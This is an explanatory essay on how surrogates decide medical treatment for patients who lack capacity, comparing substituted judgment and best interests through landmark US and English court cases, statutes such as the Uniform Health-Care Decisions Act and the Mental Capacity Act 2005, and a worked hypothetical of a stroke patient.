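# Substituted Judgment and Best Interests: Deciding for People Who Cannot Decide

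## What are surrogates asked to do when a patient cannot decide?

Law and medical ethics offer two main standards to someone who has to make a medical decision for another person. Under substituted judgment, the decider tries to make the choice the patient would have made. Under best interests, the decider makes the choice that most benefits the patient. Doctors must normally get an adult's informed consent before treatment, and an adult who understands what is at stake may refuse even treatment that would save their life. The standards are needed because a patient who is unconscious, delirious or far into dementia can neither consent nor refuse, and somebody still has to decide, sometimes within hours.

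In his encyclopedia entry *Surrogate Decision-Making*, Brock bases the consent rule on two values, the patient's well-being and self-determination, which is a person's interest in making the important decisions of their life according to their own values. These seldom conflict while patients can speak for themselves, because most people choose what suits their own values and plans, but they can conflict when someone else chooses.

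### Capacity

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Older legal writing calls people without it "incompetent". *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* (1983), a report by the US President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine and Biomedical and Behavioral Research, lists three abilities to assess. The patient should be able to understand the relevant information, communicate with the people giving care, and reason about the alternatives in light of reasonably stable values and goals.

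The test of capacity applies to one decision at a time. Someone who cannot follow a comparison of two cancer treatments may still be able to say who should speak for them. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model statute for American states to adopt, also recognizes that a person may lack capacity for one decision and keep it for others. A diagnosis does not settle whether someone has capacity. The President's Commission thought that an informed layperson could judge capacity, and that neither a psychiatric illness nor a very odd choice proves incapacity, though either may be a reason to look harder. Its example of a hard case was an elderly woman in Tennessee with gangrenous feet, who was lucid and articulate. She wanted both to live and to keep her feet, and would not accept that she could not have both.

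An assessor can err by overruling a patient who could have decided, or by leaving one who could not to bear the consequences. Usually the treating doctor makes the assessment and no court reviews it. The President's Commission accepted this practice on condition that hospitals review findings of incapacity, and it urged doctors to treat the cause of the incapacity where they could. Under the ethical code of the American Medical Association (AMA), physicians should still involve impaired patients in their own care as far as possible.

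### Who becomes the surrogate

A surrogate is the person who decides for a patient without capacity. Surrogates get their authority in one of three ways, and the Uniform Law Commission has a term for each kind of surrogate. An *agent* is someone the patient appointed in advance through a power of attorney for health care. A *guardian* gets authority from a court. A *default surrogate*, usually a relative, gets it from a statute when the patient appointed nobody. This role exists largely so that families can avoid going to court.

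Most states rank potential surrogates. An older count, reproduced by the debate website ProCon, found 38 states where the role goes to the highest-ranked person who is available and willing, such as the spouse or, failing that, the children. The President's Commission had been wary of such formulas and wanted the clinician to find whoever knew the patient best. It had heard testimony about a man whose only relative, a daughter on the West Coast, had not seen him for 20 years. He had spent those years living with a drinking companion, but a next-of-kin ranking would put the daughter first.

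The President's Commission argued for relatives as surrogates because they usually care most about the patient and know most about the patient's values, and because the family is a social unit whose private decisions the state should be slow to disturb. Brock adds that most patients would have picked a close relative. These grounds can lead to different conclusions. For example, an estranged daughter has very little authority if it comes from knowing the patient, but she keeps some if it comes from respect for families. Brock (1996), in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*, treats the grounds as compatible, so several may apply in one case, and examines what each implies for the standard the surrogate should follow. On any of these grounds, evidence of abuse, a serious conflict of interest, or a plan to ignore the patient's known values can disqualify a relative.

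Patients often need surrogates. A prospective observational study followed patients aged 65 or older on the general medical wards and medical intensive care units of two hospitals in one Midwestern American city. Nearly half of those who faced significant decisions needed a surrogate for at least some of them. Two hospitals in one city are too few to establish a national rate, and surgical wards may differ. In intensive care, the share of patients who need a surrogate can be as high as 95%.

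*Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* describes 748 surrogates of intensive care patients. Spouses made up 39% of them and children 33%. Their average age was 56, nearly three-quarters were women, and half had been surrogates before. Only 40% of the patients had completed an advance directive before they came into hospital. That share may not hold elsewhere, because the sample came from a clinical trial and was 85% white. A third of the patients died in intensive care. In 92% of those deaths, the patient's care already included limits on life support, so most of these deaths involved a decision about treatment.

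### The order of the standards

In an advance directive, a patient who has capacity gives instructions about future treatment or names a surrogate. People often call these instructions a living will. A directive need not be a formal document, and the AMA's *Advance Directives* (2022) covers oral statements as well as written ones. But courts are more likely to honour a written instruction, because it is clearer that the person said it and meant it to govern their care.

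The usual teaching gives surrogates three standards to apply in order. The surrogate first follows the patient's known wishes, if the patient left instructions that bear on the decision. If not, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, which means inferring what the patient would have chosen from what the surrogate knows about them. If the surrogate knows too little to do this, or if the patient never had capacity, the surrogate decides according to the patient's best interests. In 1983 the President's Commission recommended the second and third standards, in that order. The classic statement of all three is Buchanan and Brock's *Deciding for Others* (1989), which sets out a theory of who should decide for such patients and by what principles. The book grew out of a 1986 article of the same title about incapacitated elderly people.

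Sources count the steps differently, though the practical result is much the same. The current AMA code treats an advance directive as one kind of evidence for substituted judgment, alongside the patient's views about how life should be lived, how they constructed their life story, and their attitudes to sickness, suffering and particular procedures. The order also appears in statutes. Utah's version of the uniform act took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the Utah Code's *Duties of agent or default surrogate* (2025), agents and default surrogates owe the patient a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of loyalty and care. A Utah physician who has to act as default surrogate may rely on an ethics committee's evaluation of the patient's best interest only if the physician does not know the patient's goals and wishes and cannot reasonably find them out.

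The reason for this order is respect for autonomy. The argument is that doctors must defer to a patient's own decision even when they think it unwise, so other people's values should not govern the decision just because the patient loses consciousness. The surrogate can still respect the patient's autonomy by following, or reconstructing, the decision the patient would have made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* calls this the orthodox legal view, on which autonomy outranks beneficence, the duty to do the patient good. The President's Commission gave a slightly different reason, that substituted judgment serves both values better than the best interests standard does, because the patient's own idea of well-being then guides the choice.

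When nobody knows the patient's wishes, surrogates are asked to decide by the patient's best interests, and here too the justifications differ. For the President's Commission, the best interests standard rests solely on protecting the patient, by criteria that society broadly shares: relief of suffering, preserved or restored functioning, and the quality and length of life. Brock describes the standard as choosing what most reasonable people would choose, because the surrogate does not know how this patient differs from most people. On his account, it looks rather like substituted judgment with almost no evidence. That description does not quite fit infants or adults who have never had capacity, because they have never been able to make decisions of their own from which a surrogate could work.

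Brock stresses that the three principles apply in different circumstances and so do not compete, though he concedes that real cases are less tidy. Many directives are vague, such as one refusing "extraordinary measures" in terminal illness, and the surrogate has to work out what the patient would have meant. A surrogate who knows only some of the patient's views must fill the gaps with judgments about the patient's welfare. The President's Commission allowed that others might justifiably depart from even a clear directive, most often because the patient had not foreseen the situation that arose. Surrogates also do not reliably follow the order of the principles. Those deciding for hospitalised older adults consider the patient's well-being more often than the patient's preferences, although they give preferences more weight when they have an advance directive.

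### One patient, two answers

A hypothetical patient, a retired surveyor of 74, is unconscious after a stroke and has developed pneumonia. Antibiotics and about two weeks on a ventilator would probably clear the infection. Her doctors think she has roughly a one in two chance of surviving and waking. If she wakes, she will need help to wash, dress and eat for the rest of her life, and she will speak only a few words. Without treatment she will die within days.

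She wrote no advance directive and appointed no agent, so the decision falls to her son. He knows that for years she told friends she would hate to depend on anyone. After she broke a hip, she turned down a room in his house and managed alone, with difficulty. When they visited her sister in a nursing home, she told him she would rather be dead than live like that. She never mentioned ventilators, antibiotics or strokes.

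Her son first looks for known wishes but finds none that settle the matter, because her remarks were about how she wanted to live and gave no instructions about treatment.

Under substituted judgment, he asks what she would decide if she could see her situation, not what he would want in her place or what he wants for her. The evidence of her wishes is fairly good because her remarks were consistent and she acted on them, at some sacrifice, after the hip fracture. Her actions matter because the President's Commission put most trust in statements that people had backed up with their own choices. The uncertain prognosis adds little to the case for treatment, since she would not regain her independence in either likely outcome, death or lifelong dependence. He would probably refuse the ventilator and ask for comfort care.

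A surrogate applying the best interests standard to the same facts would weigh the four considerations in the AMA code: the pain and suffering the treatment involves, the degree of and potential for benefit, the impairments that may result from it, and the quality of life as the patient experiences it. Two weeks on a ventilator is a burden, but a short one, and she is unconscious. The possible benefit is years of life. The disability would come from the stroke, not the treatment. If she wakes, she may well enjoy food, music and her son's visits, whatever she once thought of such a life. The surrogate would therefore authorise treatment, perhaps agreeing to review the decision after two weeks.

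Under the usual order of standards, the son's first answer prevails if the evidence for it is strong enough. The President's Commission required stronger evidence where a mistake would be grave and irreversible. It reasoned that a competent adult may refuse a life-saving blood transfusion, but a surrogate who refuses one needs more direct confirmation of the patient's values than a generally expressed dislike of transfusions. If the surveyor's remarks are strong enough, she dies this week, but if they fall just short, her son moves to the next standard and she goes on the ventilator. American courts have differed on how strong the evidence must be.

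The gap between the two answers also depends on whether the surrogate judges interests by a general standard or by what matters to the particular patient. The traditional standard is what a "reasonable" person would want, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person's best interests are what is best for that person, which may include succeeding at what they care about. A surrogate who counts the surveyor's independence as part of her good will find the decision much closer.

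### What would she choose, and why should that settle it?

The son and a doctor who disagrees with him could be arguing about either of two things. The first is what his mother would choose, which is a question about her that they can get right or wrong. Brock cautions that relatives are often wrong about patients' wishes and that doctors tend to do worse. Surrogates' predictions match patients' own answers in about 68% of cases.

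The other question is why her hypothetical choice should decide the matter. When doctors obey a conscious patient's refusal, they respect a choice she is making. The surveyor is not making one, so her son would be respecting his own conclusion about what she would choose. The President's Commission acknowledged a version of this problem even for written directives, which in its view lack one important attribute of self-determination, because the patient makes no active choice at the time of the decision.

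Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* recounts an argument by the philosopher Daniel Brudney. When we ask what patients would choose if they could decide, they are unable to exercise agency, so it is hard to see how answering the question respects their agency. He suggests that we care about authenticity, the fit between how a life goes and the person whose life it is. But if authenticity matters because it is part of a person's good, it is one of her interests, to be weighed with comfort and survival. The surveyor's son could then be certain that his mother would have refused the ventilator and still have to ask whether refusing it is best for her.

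## How did American courts come to use substituted judgment?

American courts took substituted judgment from English property law. *Tipping the Scales* (2016) traces the doctrine to 1816, when English judges used it to make gifts from the estate of someone who could not manage their own affairs. The paper is a Boston College Law Review note from the late 1990s that an autism website later reposted.

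In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), a relative of an insane man named Hinde asked for an allowance from his income, which was more than his care required. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, would not give the money away for the relative's sake, because his duty was to Hinde alone. But he thought the court could do for Hinde what Hinde would probably have done himself, and that a rich man would rather see his family decently supported than be disgraced by their begging. Because Hinde's probable choice would also benefit him, Lord Eldon did not have to decide whether choice or benefit mattered more.

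Later chancellors made allowances on the same principle for an illegitimate child's education and for two needy nephews, although Lord Cottenham, who granted the nephews' allowance, seriously doubted that he had the power to do so. By the 1840s a New York chancery court was also acting as it thought the incapable person would have acted if of sound mind. All of these cases were about money the owner did not need, so a judge's wrong guess cost the incapable person some surplus income.

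### The first medical cases

In *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969) the Kentucky Court of Appeals, then the state's highest court, extended the doctrine to decisions about a person's body. Tommy Strunk, 28, had a fatal kidney disease. His brother Jerry, 27, lived in a state institution, had a mental age of about six, and was the only family member whose kidney was a suitable match. Their mother asked the court to allow the transplant. It agreed by four votes to three, holding that its power to act for an incapable person covered his property and everything else that affected his well-being.

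The lower court had found, on psychiatric evidence, that Jerry depended heavily on his brother and would suffer more from losing him than from losing a kidney. The dissenting judges thought such forecasts too vague to justify an operation that would do Jerry no physical good. Neither side had evidence of what Jerry would have decided about donating organs had he been able to, and it is hard to imagine any. Although the court spoke of substituted judgment, it was deciding what was in Jerry's best interests, broadly understood. *Surrogate Decision-Making Standards for Guardians* (Whitton and Frolik, 2012) points out that reasonable people disagree about whether best interests include only the consequences for the incapable person or also consequences for others that the person might have cared about. The *Strunk* court avoided the issue by counting Tommy's survival as a benefit to Jerry.

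Karen Ann Quinlan's case brought the doctrine into decisions about life support. She stopped breathing in April 1975, aged 21, and was left in a persistent vegetative state, in which patients sleep and wake but have no awareness. Her father asked a court to appoint him guardian with the power to have her respirator turned off. Her doctors would not turn it off, and the trial judge denied his request.

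In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled for Karen Quinlan's father. It held that the constitutional right of privacy includes a right to refuse treatment, and that the state's interest in keeping a patient alive weakens as the treatment becomes more invasive and the prognosis worse. The court had no doubt that Quinlan could have refused the respirator if she had become lucid for a moment and understood her condition. It reasoned that she should not lose this right because she could not exercise it, and that the only practical way to preserve it was to let her guardian and family judge whether she would have used it. Her doctors could withdraw the respirator without legal liability if they saw no reasonable possibility that she would regain awareness and a hospital ethics committee agreed.

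The court had very little evidence about Quinlan herself. Friends had heard her say that she would not want machines to keep her alive, but the judges set these remarks aside as too remote and impersonal. They relied instead on the family's judgment and on their own belief that the overwhelming majority of people would make the same choice. In effect, they were predicting her choice from the choices of people in general. (Quinlan's doctors weaned her off the respirator in 1976. She went on breathing without it and died in 1985.)

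### Joseph Saikewicz and the patient who never had capacity

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court faced a harder case in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977). Joseph Saikewicz was 67 and had lived in state institutions since he was 14. He had a mental age under three and communicated by gestures and grunts. In 1976 he developed a form of acute leukaemia. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 50% chance of remission, usually for two to thirteen months, but would have made him very ill. Without it he would die within weeks or months, probably without pain. His only family, two sisters, preferred not to be involved.

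The probate judge decided against chemotherapy, and the higher court upheld his decision. Evidence in the case suggested that most people with this leukaemia choose treatment. The court did not follow the majority's choice, because those patients understand why treatment makes them sick and can hope to benefit from it. Strangers would have had to restrain Saikewicz for infusions that made him ill, for reasons he could not understand. The court wanted to identify his own "wants and needs". It held that the decision should be the one he would make if he were competent but took into account, as one factor, his present and future incompetency.

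This instruction is hard to make sense of. The person choosing has to be competent, or there is no choice to respect, yet he also has to be facing chemotherapy as someone who will not understand it. A competent Saikewicz would have lived a different life and formed opinions and attachments that the real man never had, and no evidence could show what they would have been. The court had to leave these out, so it could consider only how treatment would feel to the real Saikewicz, weighing nausea, fear and restraint against some extra months of life. Someone applying a best interests standard would weigh the same facts. The result seems right, and the court paid close attention to his experience, but it did not discover a choice of his.

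In *In re Storar* (1981), New York's highest court refused to use substituted judgment for a man who had never been competent. John Storar was 52, with a mental age of about 18 months and terminal bladder cancer. He was losing blood, and his mother, who visited him almost daily, wanted the transfusions stopped because they distressed him. The court, which ruled after Storar had died, compared asking what he would want if he were competent to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" It treated him as it would a child because he had always been incapable. A parent may not refuse life-saving treatment for a child, even out of love, so the hospital had been entitled to give the transfusions.

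The same opinion dealt with Brother Joseph Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic religious order who had fallen into a vegetative state after an operation. Fox had discussed the Quinlan case with members of his order and told them he would not want life support in her situation. In his case the court accepted that the evidence was clear and allowed the removal of his respirator. Because Fox had made a decision while he still could, the court did not have to construct one for him.

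### Is the doctrine a legal fiction?

Harmon (1990), in *Falling Off The Vine*, argued that substituted judgment is a legal fiction, a statement that judges treat as true, although they know it is false or cannot tell, in order to reach a result that existing rules would not otherwise allow. In *Whitbread*, Lord Eldon used the fiction to spend a man's surplus on the man's family. In the medical cases, courts use it to describe a patient as exercising a right when a judge or guardian has made the choice. The worry is that the language of self-determination hides whose values settled the matter, especially when there is little evidence of what the patient wanted. For example, if Jerry Strunk's operation counts as his own choice, almost anything done to him could be described the same way.

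The best reply is to separate patients who once had capacity from those who never did. If a patient once had capacity, "she would have refused" is a claim about a real person who made statements and decisions, and the evidence for it can be strong or weak. Courts make similar inferences in other fields. A judge assessing damages for a young man's brain injury has to estimate what he would have earned without it, and nobody calls the estimate a fiction just because the career never happened.

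This reply shows that the inference can be honest, but it does not explain why the law should act on it. Toomey (2024), in *Love, Liberalism, Substituted Judgment*, offers one explanation. He starts with temporary incapacity, such as a psychotic episode, and argues that making the decision the person would have made is an act of love. By love he means at least intimate knowledge of another person's identity and concern for it. He then gives three reasons why the law might treat permanent incapacity as if it were temporary: the prognosis of brain disorders is often uncertain, people's love for others is part of who they are, and on many worldviews the incapacity really is temporary.

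The last of these reasons will persuade only people who think the law should accommodate such worldviews. The account also depends on someone knowing the patient well, and nobody involved in Saikewicz's case did. A devoted carer could have known what frightened or pleased him. That would have been excellent evidence about his welfare but very weak evidence about his views on chemotherapy.

The Massachusetts court defended *Saikewicz* because it feared that, without substituted judgment, incapable people would lose the right to refuse treatment and the state would treat them in every case. But a best interests standard would also prevent this if it let guardians refuse treatment whose burdens exceed its benefits, and nobody would have to imagine what the person would choose. Harmon's criticism is therefore correct for people who never had capacity, but not for those who left good evidence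 of their wishes. Massachusetts still kept the doctrine. By the time of *Tipping the Scales*, courts had used it to decide on sterilisation, antipsychotic drugs, organ removal and aversive therapy, which tries to change behaviour with unpleasant stimuli.

### Conroy's three tests

Many patients fall between Brother Fox and John Storar because they once had capacity but left only limited evidence of their wishes. The New Jersey Supreme Court wrote rules for them in *In re Conroy* (1985). Claire Conroy was 84 and lived in a nursing home. She had severe dementia, diabetes, a gangrenous leg and bedsores. She could not speak, and she could not swallow enough to live on, so staff fed her through a tube in her nose. She was awake some of the time, moaned when moved, and sometimes smiled when someone combed her hair. Her nephew, who was her guardian, wanted the tube removed and testified that she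 had avoided doctors all her life.

The court laid down three tests for nursing home residents like her, who had once had capacity and would probably die within about a year even with treatment. Each successive test requires less evidence of what the patient wanted and more evidence that treatment is a burden.

1. Under the *subjective* test, a surrogate may refuse treatment when it is clear that this particular patient would have refused it in these circumstances. The evidence can include a living will, remarks to family or friends, religious beliefs, reactions to other people's treatment, and the patient's own past medical decisions. Specific, considered and consistent statements count for more than casual ones. The surrogate does not have to show that the treatment is painful or that refusing it is wise.

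2. Under the *limited-objective* test, the surrogate needs only some trustworthy evidence that the patient would have refused. The surrogate must also be satisfied that the burdens of the patient's continued life with the treatment clearly outweigh its benefits. Burdens here mean unavoidable pain and suffering, and benefits mean whatever physical pleasure, emotional enjoyment or intellectual satisfaction the patient can still have.

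3. The *pure-objective* test is for patients who left no trustworthy evidence. The burdens must clearly and markedly outweigh the benefits, and the patient must be in such severe, recurring and unavoidable pain that giving the treatment would be inhumane. Even then, the surrogate may not refuse it if the patient once said that they would want to stay alive despite the pain.

The court acknowledged that the pure-objective test is not based on self-determination. It also refused to let surrogates weigh a patient's social usefulness or the worth of the patient's life to others. Conroy herself would not have met any of the three tests. The evidence of her wishes was strong enough for the limited-objective test but not for the subjective one, and nobody had properly established how much pain she was in. She had died with the tube in place while the case was on appeal. The court also admitted that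 it had been wrong, nine years earlier, to disregard what Karen Quinlan had told her friends.

Justice Handler, who dissented in part, objected that under the two objective tests, pain was almost the only burden that mattered. Some people would find total dependence or the loss of privacy worse. His objection seems right, but a surrogate who lacks evidence of the patient's views cannot tell whether the patient was one of those people, while pain is bad for nearly everyone. The tests also do not work for patients who feel nothing, because there is no pleasure or pain to weigh. In 1987 the same court accepted this for patients in a vegetative state and stopped applying the tests to them, leaving families to decide based on what they knew of the patient.

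### Cruzan and the standard of proof

*Conroy* made the required strength of evidence depend on the patient's condition. Missouri instead had a single high standard, "clear and convincing" evidence of the patient's wishes, and the US Supreme Court considered whether the Constitution allowed it in *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990). Nancy Cruzan was 25 when a car crash in January 1983 left her in a persistent vegetative state. Surgeons put a feeding tube into her stomach. When her parents later asked to have it removed, the state hospital refused to act without a court order. Their main evidence was that Cruzan had told a housemate she would not want to live unless she could live at least halfway normally. The trial judge thought this was enough, but Missouri's Supreme Court ruled that it did not meet the state's standard.

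American civil courts usually decide facts on the preponderance of the evidence, so a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, but lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court upheld Missouri's rule requiring clear and convincing evidence by five votes to four. It assumed that a competent person has a constitutional right to refuse even food and water delivered by tube. But Cruzan could not exercise the right herself, and a state could demand strong proof before letting others exercise it for her. The Constitution did not require Missouri to defer to her parents, however loving, because their view might not match hers.

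Chief Justice Rehnquist's main argument was that a state may require a higher standard of proof for stopping treatment because nobody can undo the result of wrongly stopping it. If a court wrongly continues treatment, the patient stays alive, and someone may still correct the mistake if new evidence turns up, the law changes or medicine advances. A higher standard makes wrongful stopping rarer, though it also makes wrongful continuing more common.

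How sure a court should be before stopping treatment depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the patient would have refused treatment, *S* the harm of wrongly stopping it and *C* the harm of wrongly continuing it. Stopping has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *S* and continuing has an expected harm of *p* × *C*, so stopping is better when *p* is greater than *S* / (*S* + *C*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. If wrongly stopping is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. No court puts a number on "clear and convincing", but a judge who requires it is treating *S* as much larger than *C*.

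Justice Brennan, writing for three of the four dissenters, denied that *S* was so much larger. He argued that a mistake in either direction was irrevocable. A patient whose doctors wrongly keep her alive loses the chance to die as she wished, and her family last remembers her in a condition she would have hated. He also objected that Missouri demanded strong proof of a wish to refuse treatment but no proof of a wish to receive it. His point about irrevocability is strong when the patient has no prospect of recovery, because the later corrections that Rehnquist had in mind are then unlikely. One such correction did occur in Cruzan's case, when former co-workers came forward after the ruling with further recollections of what she had said. Missouri withdrew from the case, and a state judge approved the removal of the tube. She died on 26 December 1990.

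The ruling allows states to require clear and convincing evidence. Most do not require it in every case, but New York did. In *In re O'Connor* (1988), its highest court had ordered tube feeding for a 77-year-old woman who had had a series of strokes, although she had repeatedly told her daughters and colleagues over the years that she would not want artificial life support. The court found her remarks too general to count as a firm decision about her present condition.

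### Conscious patients

State courts have demanded stronger evidence of a patient's wishes when the patient, unlike Quinlan, Fox and Cruzan, is aware. Michael Martin suffered a severe brain injury when a train hit his car in 1987. He could not walk or talk and depended on a feeding tube, but he recognised faces and could sometimes answer simple questions by nodding. His wife wanted the tube removed. She testified that he had told her several times, often after they had watched films about people with disabling conditions, that he would not want to live like that. His mother and sister opposed her, and in *In re Martin* (1995) the Michigan Supreme Court sided with them. It required proof that Martin had made a serious, well-thought-out and consistent decision to refuse treatment in these exact circumstances or highly similar ones, and it took his remarks to be about people who were terminally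 ill or unconscious. It also refused to apply a less demanding test, such as *Conroy*'s limited-objective test.

The California Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Conservatorship of Wendland* (2001). Robert Wendland crashed his truck and was in a coma for more than a year. When he woke, he was partly paralysed and could not speak, but with prompting he could throw a ball or move a wheelchair. Shortly before the crash, when his father-in-law was dying on a ventilator, he had said that he would never want to live like that. His daughter remembered him saying that he would not want to live if he could not feed himself, talk or provide for his family. A doctor later asked him questions using a yes or no device. He answered several, but not the question of whether he wanted to die. His wife, as his conservator (California's term for a guardian), refused to let doctors replace his feeding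 tube, and his mother went to court.

The relevant California statute told conservators to follow the patient's known wishes and otherwise the patient's best interests, but it did not set a level of proof. The court interpreted the statute to require clear and convincing evidence when a conservator wants to withhold food and water from a conscious patient who is not terminally ill. The evidence must show either that the patient would have wanted this or that it is in the patient's best interests. The court found that Wendland's wife had not shown either. The rule applies only to conservators, not to an agent whom the patient chose. Wendland died of pneumonia shortly before the judgment.

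These courts had two good reasons for caution. A conscious patient can still enjoy things, so wrongly stopping treatment harms him more than it would harm Cruzan. He may also have come to see his life differently since he made his remarks. But only a conscious patient can suffer from wrongly continued treatment, so *C* rises along with *S*. Michigan's rule gives little weight to that, and it is very hard to satisfy, because few healthy people describe in advance the exact disability they will end up with. The surveyor's remarks about her sister's nursing home are more specific than most, but a court following *Martin* might still find them insufficient if she woke.

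### What the statutes now require

Most surrogates never see a judge and get their instructions from statutes. The Uniform Law Commission wrote a model act in 1993 and replaced it in 2023. New York abandoned its strict rule with the Family Health Care Decisions Act, signed in March 2010 and effective that June.

| | What the surrogate follows first | If wishes are unknown | Further condition for refusing life-sustaining treatment |
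|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Act, 1993 | The patient's instructions, and other wishes the surrogate knows | Best interests, considering the patient's known values | No general condition |
| Uniform Act, 2023 | The patient's directive, and goals, preferences and wishes that the surrogate knows or can reasonably find out | Best interests, giving most weight to what the patient expresses now, and considering the patient's values and the risks and benefits | No general condition |
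| New York, 2010 | The patient's wishes, including religious and moral beliefs | Best interests, including dignity, preservation of life, function and relief of suffering | Doctors must confirm one of a set of grave medical conditions |

None of the three requires clear and convincing evidence of the patient's wishes. The two uniform acts differ mainly in how much the surrogate must find out and how much the patient's present behaviour counts. Under the 1993 text, a surrogate could rely on what they already knew, while the 2023 text also covers what they could reasonably discover. Under the 2023 text, a surrogate who reaches the best interests stage also considers the patient's present expressions, including gestures and other nonverbal signs, which would matter for someone like Claire Conroy. Delaware was the first state to adopt the 2023 Act, in 2024, and Utah's version followed.

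New York changed its law 17 years after the first bill. A state task force had recommended the change in 1992, after hearing of cases where the family, the doctors and even an ethics committee agreed that a dying patient would want comfort care, but the law required treatment to continue because the patient had left too little evidence of their wishes. Rabbi David Bleich, a member of the task force, dissented. He argued that a surrogate's decision, unlike an advance directive or the appointment of an agent, is not an extension of the patient's autonomy. The bill then stalled, largely over whether to recognise domestic partners as surrogates and whether surrogates for pregnant patients had to consider the fetus.

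The final law partly addresses Bleich's objection, because it does not rely entirely on inferred wishes. A surrogate may refuse life-sustaining treatment if it would be an extraordinary burden and the patient is either permanently unconscious or likely to die within six months even with treatment. The surrogate may also refuse it if the patient's condition is irreversible and the treatment would be inhumane or extraordinarily burdensome. A second doctor must agree with the medical findings. These conditions resemble *Conroy*'s objective tests, except that New York applies them even when the family has good evidence of the patient's wishes. A separate 2002 law covers people with developmental disabilities and directs guardians to consider the person's best interests and, where they can be determined, the person's wishes. Under that law, John Storar's mother would have had a legal way to stop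 the transfusions.

Guardians have had less guidance outside medicine. Whitton and Frolik reviewed the main adult guardianship statutes of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands as they stood around 2012. They found no general decision-making standard in 28 of the 52 jurisdictions. Eighteen statutes had some substituted judgment language, usually combined with best interests, and six mentioned only best interests. Their count of 18 is generous and includes Michigan because its guardians must consult the incapable person before major decisions when communication is possible. Of the 28 statutes without a general standard, 14 give a guardian roughly the powers of a parent over a child, which lawyers have customarily taken to mean acting in the person's best interests. Some states without a general standard do set one for medical decisions. Delaware's, at that time,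 put the patient's best interests ahead of the patient's personal beliefs.

Under either uniform act, the surveyor's son could treat her remarks about dependence as known wishes and refuse the ventilator without going to court, unless someone challenged him. In New York, her case would also have to meet one of the medical conditions. She is not permanently unconscious, as far as anyone can tell, and with treatment she may live for years, so he would have to persuade two doctors that her disability is irreversible and that a fortnight on a ventilator would be extraordinarily burdensome to her.

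## Why do other legal systems use best interests or the person's will and preferences?

English judges considered the American doctrine closely in 1993 and declined to adopt it. Anthony Bland was 17 when the crush at Hillsborough football ground on 15 April 1989 damaged his chest and deprived his brain of oxygen. He survived in a persistent vegetative state, like Karen Quinlan and Nancy Cruzan, and nurses fed him through a tube in his nose. Every doctor who examined him agreed that he would never recover. His consultant wanted to stop the feeding, with his parents' support, but a coroner warned the consultant that he might be prosecuted. So the hospital trust asked the courts to declare that stopping would be lawful. The Official Solicitor, a public official who represents people without capacity in court, argued that it would be murder.

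In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993) the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled for the trust. Bland had never said what he would want in such a condition. His father testified that his son "certainly wouldn't want to be left like he is". A court following *Quinlan* could have accepted this as the family's judgment of what Bland would choose, but the Lords decided the case without relying on it.

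Lord Goff's reason was mainly legal. American courts let a guardian exercise the patient's right to refuse, but in England at that time nobody had the power to consent to or refuse medical treatment for an incapable adult. In a 1990 case about sterilisation, the Lords had held that doctors may give such a patient whatever treatment is necessary in her best interests. Lord Goff saw no reason to use a different test for stopping treatment.

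Lord Mustill objected to substituted judgment itself. He thought it meaningless to imagine a patient who cannot know anything and then ask whether he would choose to die because he is in that condition. He called the idea "simply a fiction" and pointed to the difficulties the Massachusetts court had got into in *Saikewicz*. As a general criticism this goes too far, because people do decide in advance what should happen to them if they lose all awareness, as Brother Fox did. Lord Mustill treated such earlier choices separately and found deciding on that basis attractive in many respects, though dangerous. His objection is much stronger in a case like Bland's, where the patient had made no earlier choice and, in Lord Mustill's view, there was nothing from which to infer one.

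The Lords reached their result by changing the question. Lord Goff said that a court should ask whether it is in the patient's best interests for doctors to go on prolonging his life by this treatment, not whether it is in his best interests to die. Bland was totally unconscious and could not improve, so the treatment did nothing for him, and his doctors had no duty to continue it. Because there was nothing to weigh, Lord Goff could not see how Bland's personality was relevant, although he accepted that it might be in cases that do require weighing. Lord Justice Hoffmann had gone further in the Court of Appeal. He thought that a patient's best interests would normally include respect for what his own views had most likely been, and that English law could therefore include substituted judgment in best interests.

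Indian judges drew on *Bland* when they first allowed the withdrawal of life support. In *Aruna Shanbaug* (2011), the Indian Supreme Court adopted a best interests approach and required High Court approval in each case. It refused a journalist's application, giving more weight to the views of the hospital staff, who had nursed Shanbaug for decades and wanted her to live. In *Common Cause* (2018), the same court recognised advance directives.

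### The checklist in section 4

Parliament took up Hoffmann's approach in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales. The Act lets adults with capacity plan ahead in two ways. They can make an *advance decision* refusing a specified treatment. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. A valid and applicable advance decision has the same force as a refusal by a conscious patient. They can also appoint an attorney under a *lasting power of attorney*. The attorney may refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly allows it, and must still act in the patient's best interests.

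Where the patient has done neither, the person proposing the treatment, usually a doctor, decides according to best interests. Relatives must be consulted where that is practicable and appropriate, but they have no power to decide. A specialist court, the Court of Protection, settles disputes. Under section 4 of the Act, whoever decides must consider all the relevant circumstances and in particular must:

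- avoid conclusions based merely on the person's age or appearance, or on a condition or behaviour that invites unjustified assumptions;
- consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when;
- encourage the person to take part in the decision as fully as possible;
- not be motivated, where the treatment is life-sustaining, by a desire to bring about the person's death;
- consider, as far as anyone can reasonably find them out, the person's past and present wishes and feelings (especially any written statement made with capacity), the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence the person's decision if they had capacity, and any other factors they would be likely to consider;
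- take into account the views of carers, of anyone the person named, and of any attorney or court-appointed deputy, particularly about those wishes and values.

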